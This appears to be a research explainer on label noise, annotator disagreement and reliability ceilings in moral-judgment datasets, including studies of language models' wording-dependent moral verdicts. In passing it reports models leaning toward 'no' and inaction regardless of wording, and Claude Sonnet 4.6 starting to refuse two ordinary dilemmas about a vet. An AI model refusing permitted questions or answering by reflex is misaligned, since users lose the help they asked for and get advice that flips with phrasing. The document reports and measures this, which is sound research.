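| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on websites | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of words in context | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic example higher than a random non-toxic one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. A toxicity classifier scored 0.97 against majority labels but 0.73 against primary labels, which reflect each annotator's settled view. Better training could do little to close that gap, because most of it comes from annotators whose settled views differ from the majority's.

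The oracle's 0.73 is not a strict limit on ROC AUC. The oracle only answers yes or no, so it gives the same score to a comment that 10% of people find toxic and one that 40% do. A classifier with graded scores could rank the second comment higher and score above 0.73. For accuracy, the majority label is the best possible answer if the estimated split is right.

That estimate is uncertain for some tasks. The credibility dataset has only 50 articles and no repeated labels, so the researchers estimated p from how well a statistical model could predict each annotator's answers. When they used this method on the toxic comments, the oracle's ROC AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.73.

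They also checked the method on 2,662 cases where an annotator had labeled the same comment at least three times, using the annotator's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction moved the accuracy estimate 27% closer to the figure based on those answers and the ROC AUC estimate 36% closer, so most of the error remained in both.

An ambivalent annotator may be content with either verdict, but the method credits a model only for matching the one she gives slightly more often. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future versions could weight errors by how much each annotator minds them.

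### When each case has only a few labels

Many datasets have about three labels per item, which makes opinion look less divided than it is. If people are split 70-30 on a case, three raters will be unanimous 37% of the time. A developer who treats the observed split as the true one will calculate an average ceiling of 79% for such cases, when the true ceiling for predicting one person's answer is 70%.

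Corrections for this can give very different results. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compared several on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions expressed in text with 3.4 annotators per item. The estimated share of a classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method, so the same classifier could seem to have much room for improvement or none. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

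A figure above 100% can't be right, because no model can reliably make fewer errors than are unavoidable. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that the ceiling may be too low, that the researchers may have calculated it for a different target, or that the test labels may have leaked to the model. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) likewise suggests that a score near or above the ceiling may be a sign that the model trained on the test set.

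### Noise in training labels

Noise in test labels also narrows the measured gap between imperfect models. If every test label has the same chance p of being a slip, a model that is right about a share a of the stable judgments will score

measured accuracy = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

With p at 8.2%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 87.6%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 83.4%. The gap between them shrinks from five points to about four. More test cases make these scores more precise without raising them.

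Noise in training labels can do less damage, because a model learns a pattern from many cases and random errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this by simulating two annotators who followed the same rule but with a lot of random error. Each labeled half of the 1,000 training cases, and both labeled all 100 test cases. A model trained on their labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at only 0.16.

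Because the annotators followed the same rule, they could just as well be one person labeling the test cases twice. A model can therefore agree with a rater more closely than she agrees with herself. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review that identified 20 real systems outperforming the agreement between annotators.

This depends on the model having the information that annotators use. In further simulations, the annotators also used a second feature that the model wasn't given. When that feature affected their labels enough, the model's accuracy was lower than the annotators' agreement with each other. A model trained on the text of TikTok comments could have this problem if its annotators had watched the videos.

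The model also needs enough labels for their errors to cancel out. In the larger kidney study, each participant's model learned only from that person's limited set of choices, so noise in the training labels probably contributed to the higher error rates for the least stable group. Noise in the test choices, which no model could predict, would also have raised those error rates.

Training a model on the share of votes for each verdict, instead of the majority verdict, can also help. In *Scruples*, this raised the model's F1 on a validation set of stories from 0.28 to 0.35 and lowered its cross-entropy slightly, from 1.043 to 1.027. The gains were small for the pairs of actions.

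### Errors that raters share

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from one answer to the next. Chew and colleagues distinguish passing errors from errors caused by the item itself, where even careful annotators can make the same mistake. A loaded description of a moral case could cause such shared errors.

Suppose a developer has 100 cases, and in ten of them the verb "forced" leads every rater to condemn an act that they would accept if it were described neutrally. If the raters all give the same answers when retested, the ceiling is 100%. A model that has learned to condemn acts described with "forced" will score 100%, while a model that judges the acts by their facts will score 90%. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help, because they would react to the verb in the same way.

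Rewording the cases can expose this kind of bias. In the invented data used earlier, the same rater's answers correlated at 0.80 when the wording stayed the same and 0.65 when it changed. A model that perfectly predicted the rater's answers to the original wording could reach √0.80, or 0.89, but one that perfectly predicted the judgment that doesn't depend on the wording could reach only √0.65, or 0.81. If a model scores 0.85 on the original cases, it must be predicting some of the raters' reactions to the wording. A developer who looked only at the score would prefer it to a model that ignored those reactions.

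### Agreement and correctness

The ceiling limits how often a model can agree with people's judgments, not how often it can be morally right. If people are evenly torn about whether to move a mother into a care home, no model can predict their individual verdicts more than half the time. The question may still have a right answer, and a model could give it every time and score 50%. If nearly everyone is confidently mistaken about a case, a model would have to make the same mistake to reach the ceiling.

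The ceiling also holds only for the annotators, guidelines, context and set of labels used to calculate it, as Inoshita notes. Raters from another country might produce a different ceiling and different majority verdicts for the same acts. *Scruples* describes its task as predicting a community's judgments, not prescribing what is right, and warns that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

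## Are language models' moral verdicts more sensitive to wording than people's?

In the few studies that tested both, language models' yes-or-no moral verdicts depended more on the wording of the question than people's did. The size of the difference varies a lot between models, and researchers have rarely given people and models the same test. Wording effects matter for labels because developers use language models as annotators and compare their verdicts with people's.

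### A tendency to answer "no"

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people's decisions in realistic dilemmas with the answers of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

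In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. Psychologists call a preference for inaction omission bias. In the other nine problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not they had to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

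Omission bias is easy to confuse with a tendency to say "no", because saying "no" to a question about whether to act usually means doing nothing. In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions to separate the two. Most of the models leaned towards "no" even when this reversed their advice, while people did not. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the exception.

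404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as whether to leave the call and help, or as whether to stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" means staying under the first wording and leaving under the second.

Suppose a model would recommend leaving 60% of the time if the wording had no effect, but a bias towards "no" switches 20% of its answers from "yes" to "no". Asked whether the user should leave, it says "yes" only 40% of the time, so it usually advises her to stay. Asked whether she should stay, it says "no" 80% of the time, so it usually advises her to leave. A user who asks only one of the questions can't tell that the other would probably have produced the opposite advice.

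The third study tested 491 people and four language models on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. This difference between people and models may not hold for every pair of opposite questions, because people often say "no" both when asked about forbidding something and when asked about allowing it.

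The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases: one trained to be a chatbot, one without that training, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. This suggests that chatbot training introduced them, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's responses are not enough to detect such problems. An annotator who sees one sensible-sounding "no" cannot tell that the model would also say "no" to the opposite question.

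### Separating the word from its position

When a model answers "no", it rejects what the question proposes, produces a particular word, and picks the option usually listed second. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the influence of each. It used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from earlier research, and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Varying how much the models reasoned before answering gave 23 configurations. The experiment made 1,353,104 requests, with no memory between them.

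In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good. Huang asked some questions with "approve" and others with "oppose". Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours this option when it has to say "yes" to do so ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability that it favours the option when it has to say "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

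A model that treats the two questions as opposites has equal values of p₊ and p₋, so its pull is zero. In the meeting example, p₊ is 0.4 and p₋ is 0.8, so the pull is −0.4. The stance is 0.2, the same as for a model that recommends helping 60% of the time under either wording.

Huang crossed the change of verb with a change in the printed order of "yes" and "no". The largest effect came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the release of September 29, 2025) with reasoning turned off:

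| Printed order | Pull towards "yes" |
|---|---|
| "Yes" first | −0.91 |
| "No" first | −0.49 |

(Huang reports the first value, and the second follows from the reported components.) The average of the two values, −0.70, is the part that doesn't depend on the order of the answers, which Huang calls the word effect. Half their difference, −0.21, is the effect of position. Sonnet 4.5 favoured both the word "no" and whichever answer came last, so the two effects reinforced each other when "yes" came first and partly cancelled out when "no" came first.

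A pull of −0.91 means that p₋ is at least 0.91 and p₊ at most 0.09. Averaged over the dilemmas, the model therefore answered "no" at least 91% of the time when asked whether it approved of the option and at least 91% of the time when asked whether it opposed it. (These estimates are less certain than most in the study because some of the planned answers were unusable.)

Someone with no view could also say "no" to both questions, since not approving of an act is different from opposing it. Huang acknowledges that treating the two questions as opposites is an assumption. But the word effect shrank sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", which neutrality can't explain. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini with no reasoning, was close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas and had a word effect of only −0.03.

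### Attachment to a verdict

Changing the printed order can't separate the word "yes" from an affirmative verdict, because saying "yes" always affirms what the question asks. Huang therefore also used neutral labels, telling the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse:

| Question | Meaning of A | Meaning of B | Affirmative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes | No | A |
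| Do you approve? | No | Yes | B |
| Do you oppose? | Yes | No | A |
| Do you oppose? | No | Yes | B |

Each row is printed in two orders, which makes eight versions. A model that always picks A, or always picks the first option, affirms half of the questions. So if a model affirms more than half of the questions across all eight versions, neither the letter nor its position can be the reason. Huang calls this verdict attachment.

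GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning had the largest verdict attachment, +0.42, which means it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time on average across the "approve" and "oppose" questions, compared with 50% for a consistent model. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, neither its pull (−0.08) nor its word effect (−0.03) was clearly different from zero.

These results are compatible because the word effect combines bias towards the word itself with bias towards the verdict. If the two simply add up, a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict and one of about −0.45 from favouring the word "no" would produce the observed −0.03. A developer who tested Luna only by reversing yes-or-no questions would conclude that it had almost no bias.

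Huang found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 5, whose verdict attachment was +0.26 or +0.32, depending on the reasoning setting, while its overall pull was +0.07 or +0.12. Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a very large pull on ordinary questions but a verdict attachment of only +0.04. Luna's verdict attachment appeared at every reasoning setting and also with other labels, such as numbers and plus and minus signs.

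However, Luna's attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 when Huang changed how the question was reversed, and none of the three results clearly differed from zero. This version asked complete questions about the two opposite courses of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". The larger figure may therefore reflect how Luna handles those two verbs more than a general tendency to affirm whatever a question proposes.

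All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, since Huang did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. The effects didn't follow a simple trend from older to newer models, so a developer can't assume that the latest release is free of them.

### When a small effect means consistency

A model that strongly favours one option in every dilemma will show little wording bias, even if wording would easily change its answers to closer cases. To separate the strength of a model's stance from its sensitivity to wording, Huang first measured the stance without yes-or-no questions. The models rated how acceptable each option was on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The wording varied, as did whether high or low numbers meant more acceptable. The stance, θ, is the average rating of the rule-breaking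 option minus that of its alternative, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Huang then modeled the two probabilities as

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), m is how far the wording shifts the model's judgment, and s is how gradually its verdict changes as θ changes. With m at 0.1 and s at 0.2, the model favours the rule-breaking option 62% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other if θ is 0. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 97%. The wording shifts the judgment by the same amount both times, but it changes far more verdicts when the case is a close call.

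This helps to interpret the models whose answers hardly changed when the question was reversed. GPT-5.4-mini with no reasoning had a word shift close to zero even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it, so its resistance to the word effect seems real. It still had a verdict attachment of +0.22. Only three dilemmas were close calls for Gemini 3 Flash, and the equations suggest that large word and position effects cancelled each other out. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had small effects of every kind, but its verdicts were so decisive that the experiment couldn't show how it would respond to closer cases.

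### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning reduced the largest effects but did not reliably remove them. It moved the pull on ordinary questions closer to zero, by 0.70 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 points for Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position but not the effect of the word. In Luna, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 with more reasoning, but the pull on ordinary questions was almost unchanged, at −0.07 to −0.09.

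Requesting more reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the model does any. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning text in 99.1% of its answers and Luna produced none in 60.5%. Studies that report only the requested setting may therefore be comparing configurations that hardly differ.

### Asking for a decision in free text

Huang also removed the answer options. The models described in their own words what they would do in each dilemma, and a separate model classified the decision. Two classifying models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and they disagreed only about whether a response committed to a decision.

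For each configuration, Huang compared the decisions in free text with the stances from the graded ratings. The median correlation across dilemmas was 0.87. This is good evidence that both methods capture much of the same judgment, since their answer formats are different. But the correlation could be just as high if one method consistently produced more support for breaking the rule than the other.

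Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the free-text responses, but this isn't strong evidence that the models usually clearly favored one option. One of the prompts began with "You must decide" and asked for a single course of action. People who have to choose between two kidney patients can give equally clear answers, even when many would rather flip a coin.

### "Case 1" or "(A)"?

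Some models change their verdict when only the labels on the options change. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked models which group a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the layout of the questions alone could produce such preferences.

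Takemoto's program labeled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" but did not divide their features evenly between the labels. In scenarios that compared a larger group with a smaller one, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore appear to prefer saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

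Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt. The first three rows below show how many valid answers differed from those to the original prompt:

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed to "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two outcomes swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| "Respond with one word only" turned into a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
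| Same answer to all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

The 16 prompts don't include an exact repeat of the original. The models' settings allowed some randomness, so a few answers would probably have changed even with identical wording. This randomness can't explain the large differences between rows, such as the 78% and 9% for Mistral 7B.

The last row is also a strict test, because one different answer out of 16 fails it. If people had an 8% chance of departing from their usual verdict each time, which fits the retest data for sacrificial dilemmas, they would give 16 identical answers in only about 25% of cases. If 28% of their verdicts were coin flips and the rest never changed, the figure would be about 72%. Llama 3.1 70B is below both figures, but the comparison is rough because the people judged different dilemmas and their labels weren't changed.

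The model's answers were also more consistent on some choices than on others. Oh and Demberg compared its answer to the original prompt with its answers to each variation under both sets of labels, and counted any disagreement among the three as a change. When the options differed only in humans versus pets, 16% of cases changed on average. When they differed only in men versus women, 70% did, close to the 75% expected from random answers. Models were highly accurate across the prompt variations when one option killed people and the other spared everyone. Like people, they were more consistent when one option was clearly better.

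According to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, the study shows that chatbots behave fundamentally differently from humans. The experiment can't establish this by itself, because no people answered the 16 versions. The four models are also older and mostly much smaller than those in Huang's experiment.

### Did people and models take the same test?

Even when people and models get identical questions, the test can still differ. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales that earlier human participants had seen. When a model refused to answer, the researchers told it to choose one of the available options and then counted its choice as an ordinary verdict.

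Another difference is that researchers compare many people with one model. The 4.6-point gap between the two wordings in Cheung and colleagues' third study is an average across people, so individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out. The study is therefore good evidence that people don't share a strong bias towards answering "no", but weaker evidence that each person is consistent.

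Extra conflict, the measure used for human framing effects, is the average of (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of the same verdict under two wordings. Sonnet 4.5's average gap of 91 percentage points means its extra conflict is at least 0.91², or 83 points. For people, an average gap of 4.6 points means extra conflict is at least 0.2 points, though the true figure could be much higher.

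People usually answer each question once, but researchers can ask a model thousands of times. Repeating a prompt gives a precise estimate of how likely the model is to say "yes" to it, but doesn't show how the model would answer other prompts. In the median configuration of Huang's graded ratings, random variation between repeats accounted for only about 10% of the variation between versions of a question. In the human retest study, about half of the ratings changed after a week with almost no rewording. A test that only repeats the question will therefore tend to make models look more reliable than people, while one that only rewords it may make them look less reliable.

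More repetitions also don't make the sample of dilemmas larger. Despite the 1.35 million requests, Huang's main results rest on 18 dilemmas, which may have been in the models' training data. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Between two rounds of data collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet.

One of the closer comparisons between people and models concerns guilt, not moral permissibility. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o (released May 13, 2024) and GPT-5.2 (released December 11, 2025) six simplified criminal cases that Polish legal professionals and laypeople had already judged. They put the evidence against the defendant either before or after the evidence in the defendant's favour, and in some versions asked for a provisional rating halfway through.

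People had rated defendants as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. The order also strongly affected GPT-4o, and affected GPT-5.2 less. Asking for a provisional rating also affected GPT-4o's final ratings, but in a different pattern from people's. Instructions to use legal expertise or deliberate carefully did not reliably remove either effect. Even this comparison was inexact, because the models read English translations of the Polish cases. But it shows that people can also be highly sensitive to how a case is presented.

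## How much do repeated labels and varied questions help?

Repeated labels reduce errors that differ from one answer to the next, and varied questions reduce errors that come from the wording or format. How much they help depends on who gives the extra answers and whose view the label is meant to capture.

### What averaging gains

The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier to calculate noise ceilings, gives the reliability of an average of n answers with independent errors, where r is the reliability of a single answer:

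reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The retest correlation for a single sacrificial dilemma averaged 0.66. If people judged each dilemma on three occasions, the average of their three ratings would have a reliability of (3 × 0.66) / (1 + 2 × 0.66), or about 0.85. Two occasions would give 0.80, five 0.91 and ten 0.95, so each extra occasion adds less than the one before.

These figures are too high if people remember and repeat their earlier answers.

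### New raters or the same rater again?

Take the invented ratings used earlier to separate noise from disagreement, in which differences between cases made up 40% of the variance, severity 10%, personal responses to particular cases 30% and occasion noise 20%. If five new raters judge each case once, averaging divides everything except the differences between cases by five:

40 / (40 + (10 + 30 + 20)/5) = 0.77

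If one rater judges each case five times, only the occasion noise shrinks:

40 / (40 + 10 + 30 + 20/5) = 0.48

Even a thousand answers from her could not raise this figure above 0.50, while two raters who answer once each reach 0.57.

Asking the same rater again is the right purchase when the aim is to model that person, as in a tool that predicts how a particular doctor would allocate a kidney. Her severity and her personal responses are then part of what the developer wants to measure. The table shows the squared correlation between the average answer and each of the two possible targets:

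| Answers averaged | View that raters share | This rater's own view |
|---|---|---|
| One from this rater | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Five from this rater | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| One each from five other raters | 0.77 | 0.38 |

Some projects need both kinds of model. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Kremer and colleagues train separate models for kidney allocation, covering individual preferences, pooled preferences and how stable those preferences are over time.

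Inel and colleagues choose the number of raters by repeatedly drawing random groups of three, four, five or more from a pilot and calculating alpha, a measure of agreement, for each group. They look for the smallest group size at which alpha hardly varies between draws. Alpha may be stable at that size but still low, so a developer should also check the reliability of the average rating.

### Votes, error rates and soft labels

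Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, calculate how often a majority vote is right, assuming that every case has one true label and that raters make independent errors. If each of three raters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each rater is independently right with probability p, and p is 0.7, the majority label is right 78% of the time with three raters and 92% with eleven. Extra raters make no difference when p is 0.5, and they make the label less accurate when p is lower.

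A majority vote also gives every rater the same weight. If three raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater alone.

The Dawid-Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates each rater's error rates without an answer key:

1. Take the majority vote on each case as a provisional answer.
2. For each rater, calculate how often she says "wrong" when the provisional answer is "wrong", and how often she says it when the provisional answer is "not wrong".
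3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each act is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the results stop changing.

Suppose rater A says "wrong" about 90% of wrong acts and 10% of acceptable ones, while raters B and C each say it about 60% and 40%. A calls the break-in wrong, and B and C disagree. If wrong and acceptable acts are equally common, the odds that the break-in is wrong are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1, so the model labels it wrong even though two of the three raters said it wasn't.

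Like majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model assumes that each case has a true answer, which in practice is whichever answer best explains the pattern of agreement. A rater with a settled minority view gets a high error rate, just as a careless rater does, and her votes count for less. The model also assumes that raters err independently, so if the verb "forced" misleads all of them, the model will give the wrong label a high probability.

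A soft label keeps the split in the votes, but its meaning depends on whether the question has a true answer. Sheng and colleagues give the example of 600 votes on one side and 400 on the other, from raters who are right 60% of the time. If the question has one true answer, the probability that the majority is right is close to 100%. If the votes are opinions, the soft label should stay at 60-40. A developer can't tell these two cases apart from the votes alone and needs other evidence, such as whether people repeat their answers in a retest.

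Belay and colleagues try to preserve differences of opinion without training a separate model for every annotator. They measure how well each pair of annotators agrees on the items they both labeled, group similar annotators, and take a majority vote within each group. For Nigerian Pidgin, this reduced 11 annotators to three groups. Across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, they report better classification than with majority voting or individual models. However, they score the results against majority labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the groups represent minority views accurately.

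### Another label or another case?

*Get Another Label?* is an early systematic study of when relabelling examples works better than labelling new ones. Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped some labels at random to simulate errors, and trained classifiers on the result. In a dataset about mushrooms, with 100 mushrooms and labels that were 60% accurate, relabelling the same mushrooms improved the classifier more than labelling new ones. With 50 mushrooms and 80% accuracy, labelling new mushrooms helped more, because relabelling the original ones a few times had already removed most of the errors.

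The cost of a new example also matters. When a new example cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate, buying five labels per example and taking the majority beat buying one label per example in 11 of the 12 datasets and tied in the other.

Choosing which examples to relabel helped further. In another test with 60% labeling accuracy, every example started with three labels. The classifiers' average accuracy was 73.7% when extra labels went to all the examples in turn, and 79.5% when they went to examples on which both the existing labels and a model's predictions were uncertain.

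This strategy could waste money on moral cases. The simulated examples all had a true answer, so enough labels would eventually settle each one. If people are evenly divided about a case, a developer using this strategy may keep paying for labels that will never settle it.

The best purchase is different for test data. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, prove that to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers, it is best to collect a single label for each of as many items as possible. For example, suppose that 20% of labels are random slips and one model is truly 5 points more accurate than the other. With one label per case, the measured gap is 3 points on average. With the majority of three labels, it is about 4 points, but the same budget covers only a third as many cases, which makes the sampling error 1.73 times as large. Relative to that error, the gap is about a quarter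 smaller than with single labels. (Single labels still understate both models' accuracy, so the developer learns which model is better but not how good it is.)

Some results from real annotators also support spreading labels over more items. In one set of emotion labels analyzed in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), the first additional vote on an item reduced the cross-entropy prediction error by 0.58, and the second by only 0.22. Spreading a fixed number of votes evenly over the items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them significantly.

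A developer can also pay for better labels instead of more of them. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares weak labels at $0.10 with high-quality labels at $1, on five tasks unrelated to ethics. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of up to $64, and buying only high-quality ones worked best above $1,024. The prices were arbitrary, so these thresholds would not apply to other projects, but the results show that the best choice can change as the budget grows.

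### Asking in several ways

Repeating a question word for word preserves any bias in its wording. In the invented ratings, reactions to the wording account for 15 of the 80 points of stable variance. The average of one rater's five answers to the same version measures her underlying view of the case with a reliability of 65/84, or 0.77. If she answers five different versions instead, averaging also divides the variance from wording by five, and the reliability rises to 65/72, or 0.90.

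Researchers can also ask half of the raters whether the break-in is wrong and the other half whether it is acceptable. Suppose 60% of people consider it wrong, but a habit of agreeing adds 8 points to the share who say "yes" to any question. Then 68% will say it is wrong and 48% will say it is acceptable, leaving 52% who say it is not acceptable. The average of 68% and 52% is 60%, so the bias cancels out.

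This works only if the two questions are true opposites. In the 1940 poll about speeches against democracy, averaging the "forbid" and "allow" answers would hide the people who would have said no to both. A developer should therefore keep the two sets of answers separate until it is clear that they measure the same judgment.

To combine several questions, researchers can fit a latent scale, meaning a scale that nobody observes directly but that explains the answers. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this with 50,070 comments from social media. Instead of asking only whether a comment was hate speech, they used ten graded questions on matters such as insult, disrespect, violence and genocide. Their model is

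ln(chance of answer k / chance of answer k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the comment's position on the scale, δ is how hard it is for a comment to get a high answer on the question, α is how reluctant the rater is to give high answers, and τₖ is how hard it is to move up to answer k from the one below. If θ is 1 and both δ and τₖ are 0, a rater with α at 0 will choose the higher of two neighbouring answers 73% of the time, and a rater with α at 2 will choose it 27% of the time, although both place the comment at the same point. Kennedy and colleagues therefore need each rater to interpret the questions consistently, but they don't need raters to agree with one another.

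The model can compare raters only if they have judged some of the same comments. Four people reviewed each comment, and every rater also judged six comments from a shared reference set. This overlap connected all 11,143 raters in a single network.

The comment scores had a reliability of 94%, but this figure is probably too high. The model treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as independent after adjusting for the comment, the question and the rater's severity. But someone who misreads a joke as an insult will probably also find it disrespectful. In the extreme case, a rater's personal response and occasion noise affect all ten answers equally. With the variance shares used above and severity removed, four raters would then give a reliability of 40 / (40 + 50/4), or 0.76. Treating their 40 answers as independent would give 0.97. Kennedy and colleagues also oversampled comments they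 expected to be hateful or supportive, and a wider spread of comments raises reliability.

They used only ratings, but a latent scale can also include choices. When a rater chooses the worse of two acts, her severity affects both equally and cancels out, leaving the Bradley-Terry model with the acts' positions as their scores. Choices then help order the acts, and yes-or-no answers help locate the point at which people start calling an act wrong.

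A single scale is appropriate only if the formats measure the same judgment. If people rate A as worse when they see each act alone but choose B as worse when they see both, no placement of A and B on one scale can fit both results. The same problem arises if a bad outcome raises ratings of blame but not of wrongness. A developer should check for such patterns before combining the answers, much as Huang compared language models' free-text decisions with their graded ratings.

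### Asking people to reconsider

The annotation tool for *MM-SCALE* asked people to reconfirm ratings that differed from a model's. It did this for 24% of the scenarios, and people changed 6.9% of the ratings they were asked to reconfirm. When those scenarios were left out, a measure of how well models ranked the rest changed by less than 0.01, so the requests had little effect on that result.

Such requests can still bias a dataset towards the model. The tool queries a rating only when it differs from the model's, so it can challenge a considered judgment but miss a slip that matches the model's rating. An annotator who realises that the request signals disagreement may also change their rating to avoid looking mistaken. The researchers did not repeat the annotation with a different model, which would have helped to show how much the labels depended on the model they used.

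A safer procedure is to select ratings at random and later ask the same annotators to judge those items again, without showing them their earlier answers or any model's rating. Changes would then be evidence of the annotators' own inconsistency. A developer could add a second group that sees the model's rating, and the difference between the groups would show how much seeing that rating influences people's answers.

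### Letting the answers determine the next question

In active learning, an algorithm uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question that is likely to be most informative. If someone has always given the kidney to the patient with more years of life to gain, another easy choice about years adds little. A choice between a patient with more years to gain and one who has waited longer may show how she weighs the two.

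Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues write in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that this approach assumes that her preferences are stable, that the algorithm uses the right kind of model for them, and that her answers contain limited noise. They tested these assumptions on simulated people, comparing random questions with two kinds of active learning. One kind chose pairs of patients that the current model could barely separate. The other, a Bayesian method, chose pairs whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences.

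The effect of changing preferences depended on the number of features. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method usually overtook random questioning again within 10 to 20 further questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods had chosen those questions to learn preferences the person no longer had. For the rest of the 50-question session, they often did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse.

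The Bayesian method kept its advantage when random error affected only the final comparison between two patients, but active learning had almost no advantage when the weights of the features varied from one question to the next. Such variation resembles ambivalence, so active learning may help least with people who are torn.

It also tends to select close calls, where answers are least stable. Suppose an algorithm gives each option in a close call an equal chance of being the person's usual choice, and she departs from that choice 14% of the time. Her answer provides about 0.42 bits of information about her usual choice. On an easier pair, the algorithm gives her usual choice a 90% probability, and she departs from it only 0.5% of the time. That answer provides about 0.44 bits. An algorithm that doesn't account for noise would calculate 1 bit for the close call and 0.47 for the easier pair,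 greatly overestimating the benefit of asking about the close call.

These simulations can't show how often real people violate the assumptions. A cautious developer can mix active questions with random ones and repeat some of both. If the model predicts new answers to the random questions well, the active questions probably haven't skewed it.

### A worked labelling budget

Suppose a developer has $1,200 to spend on short moral cases. *MM-SCALE* set its pay at $12 an hour, and at that rate an answer that takes 30 seconds costs $0.10. (Kennedy and colleagues paid $7 for 26 comments, or $0.27 per comment, but each comment came with ten questions.) Suppose also that each new case costs $0.50 to write and check. With the variance shares used above, the developer could buy:

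| Raters per case | Cases | Reliability as a measure of the shared view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 480 | 0.93 |

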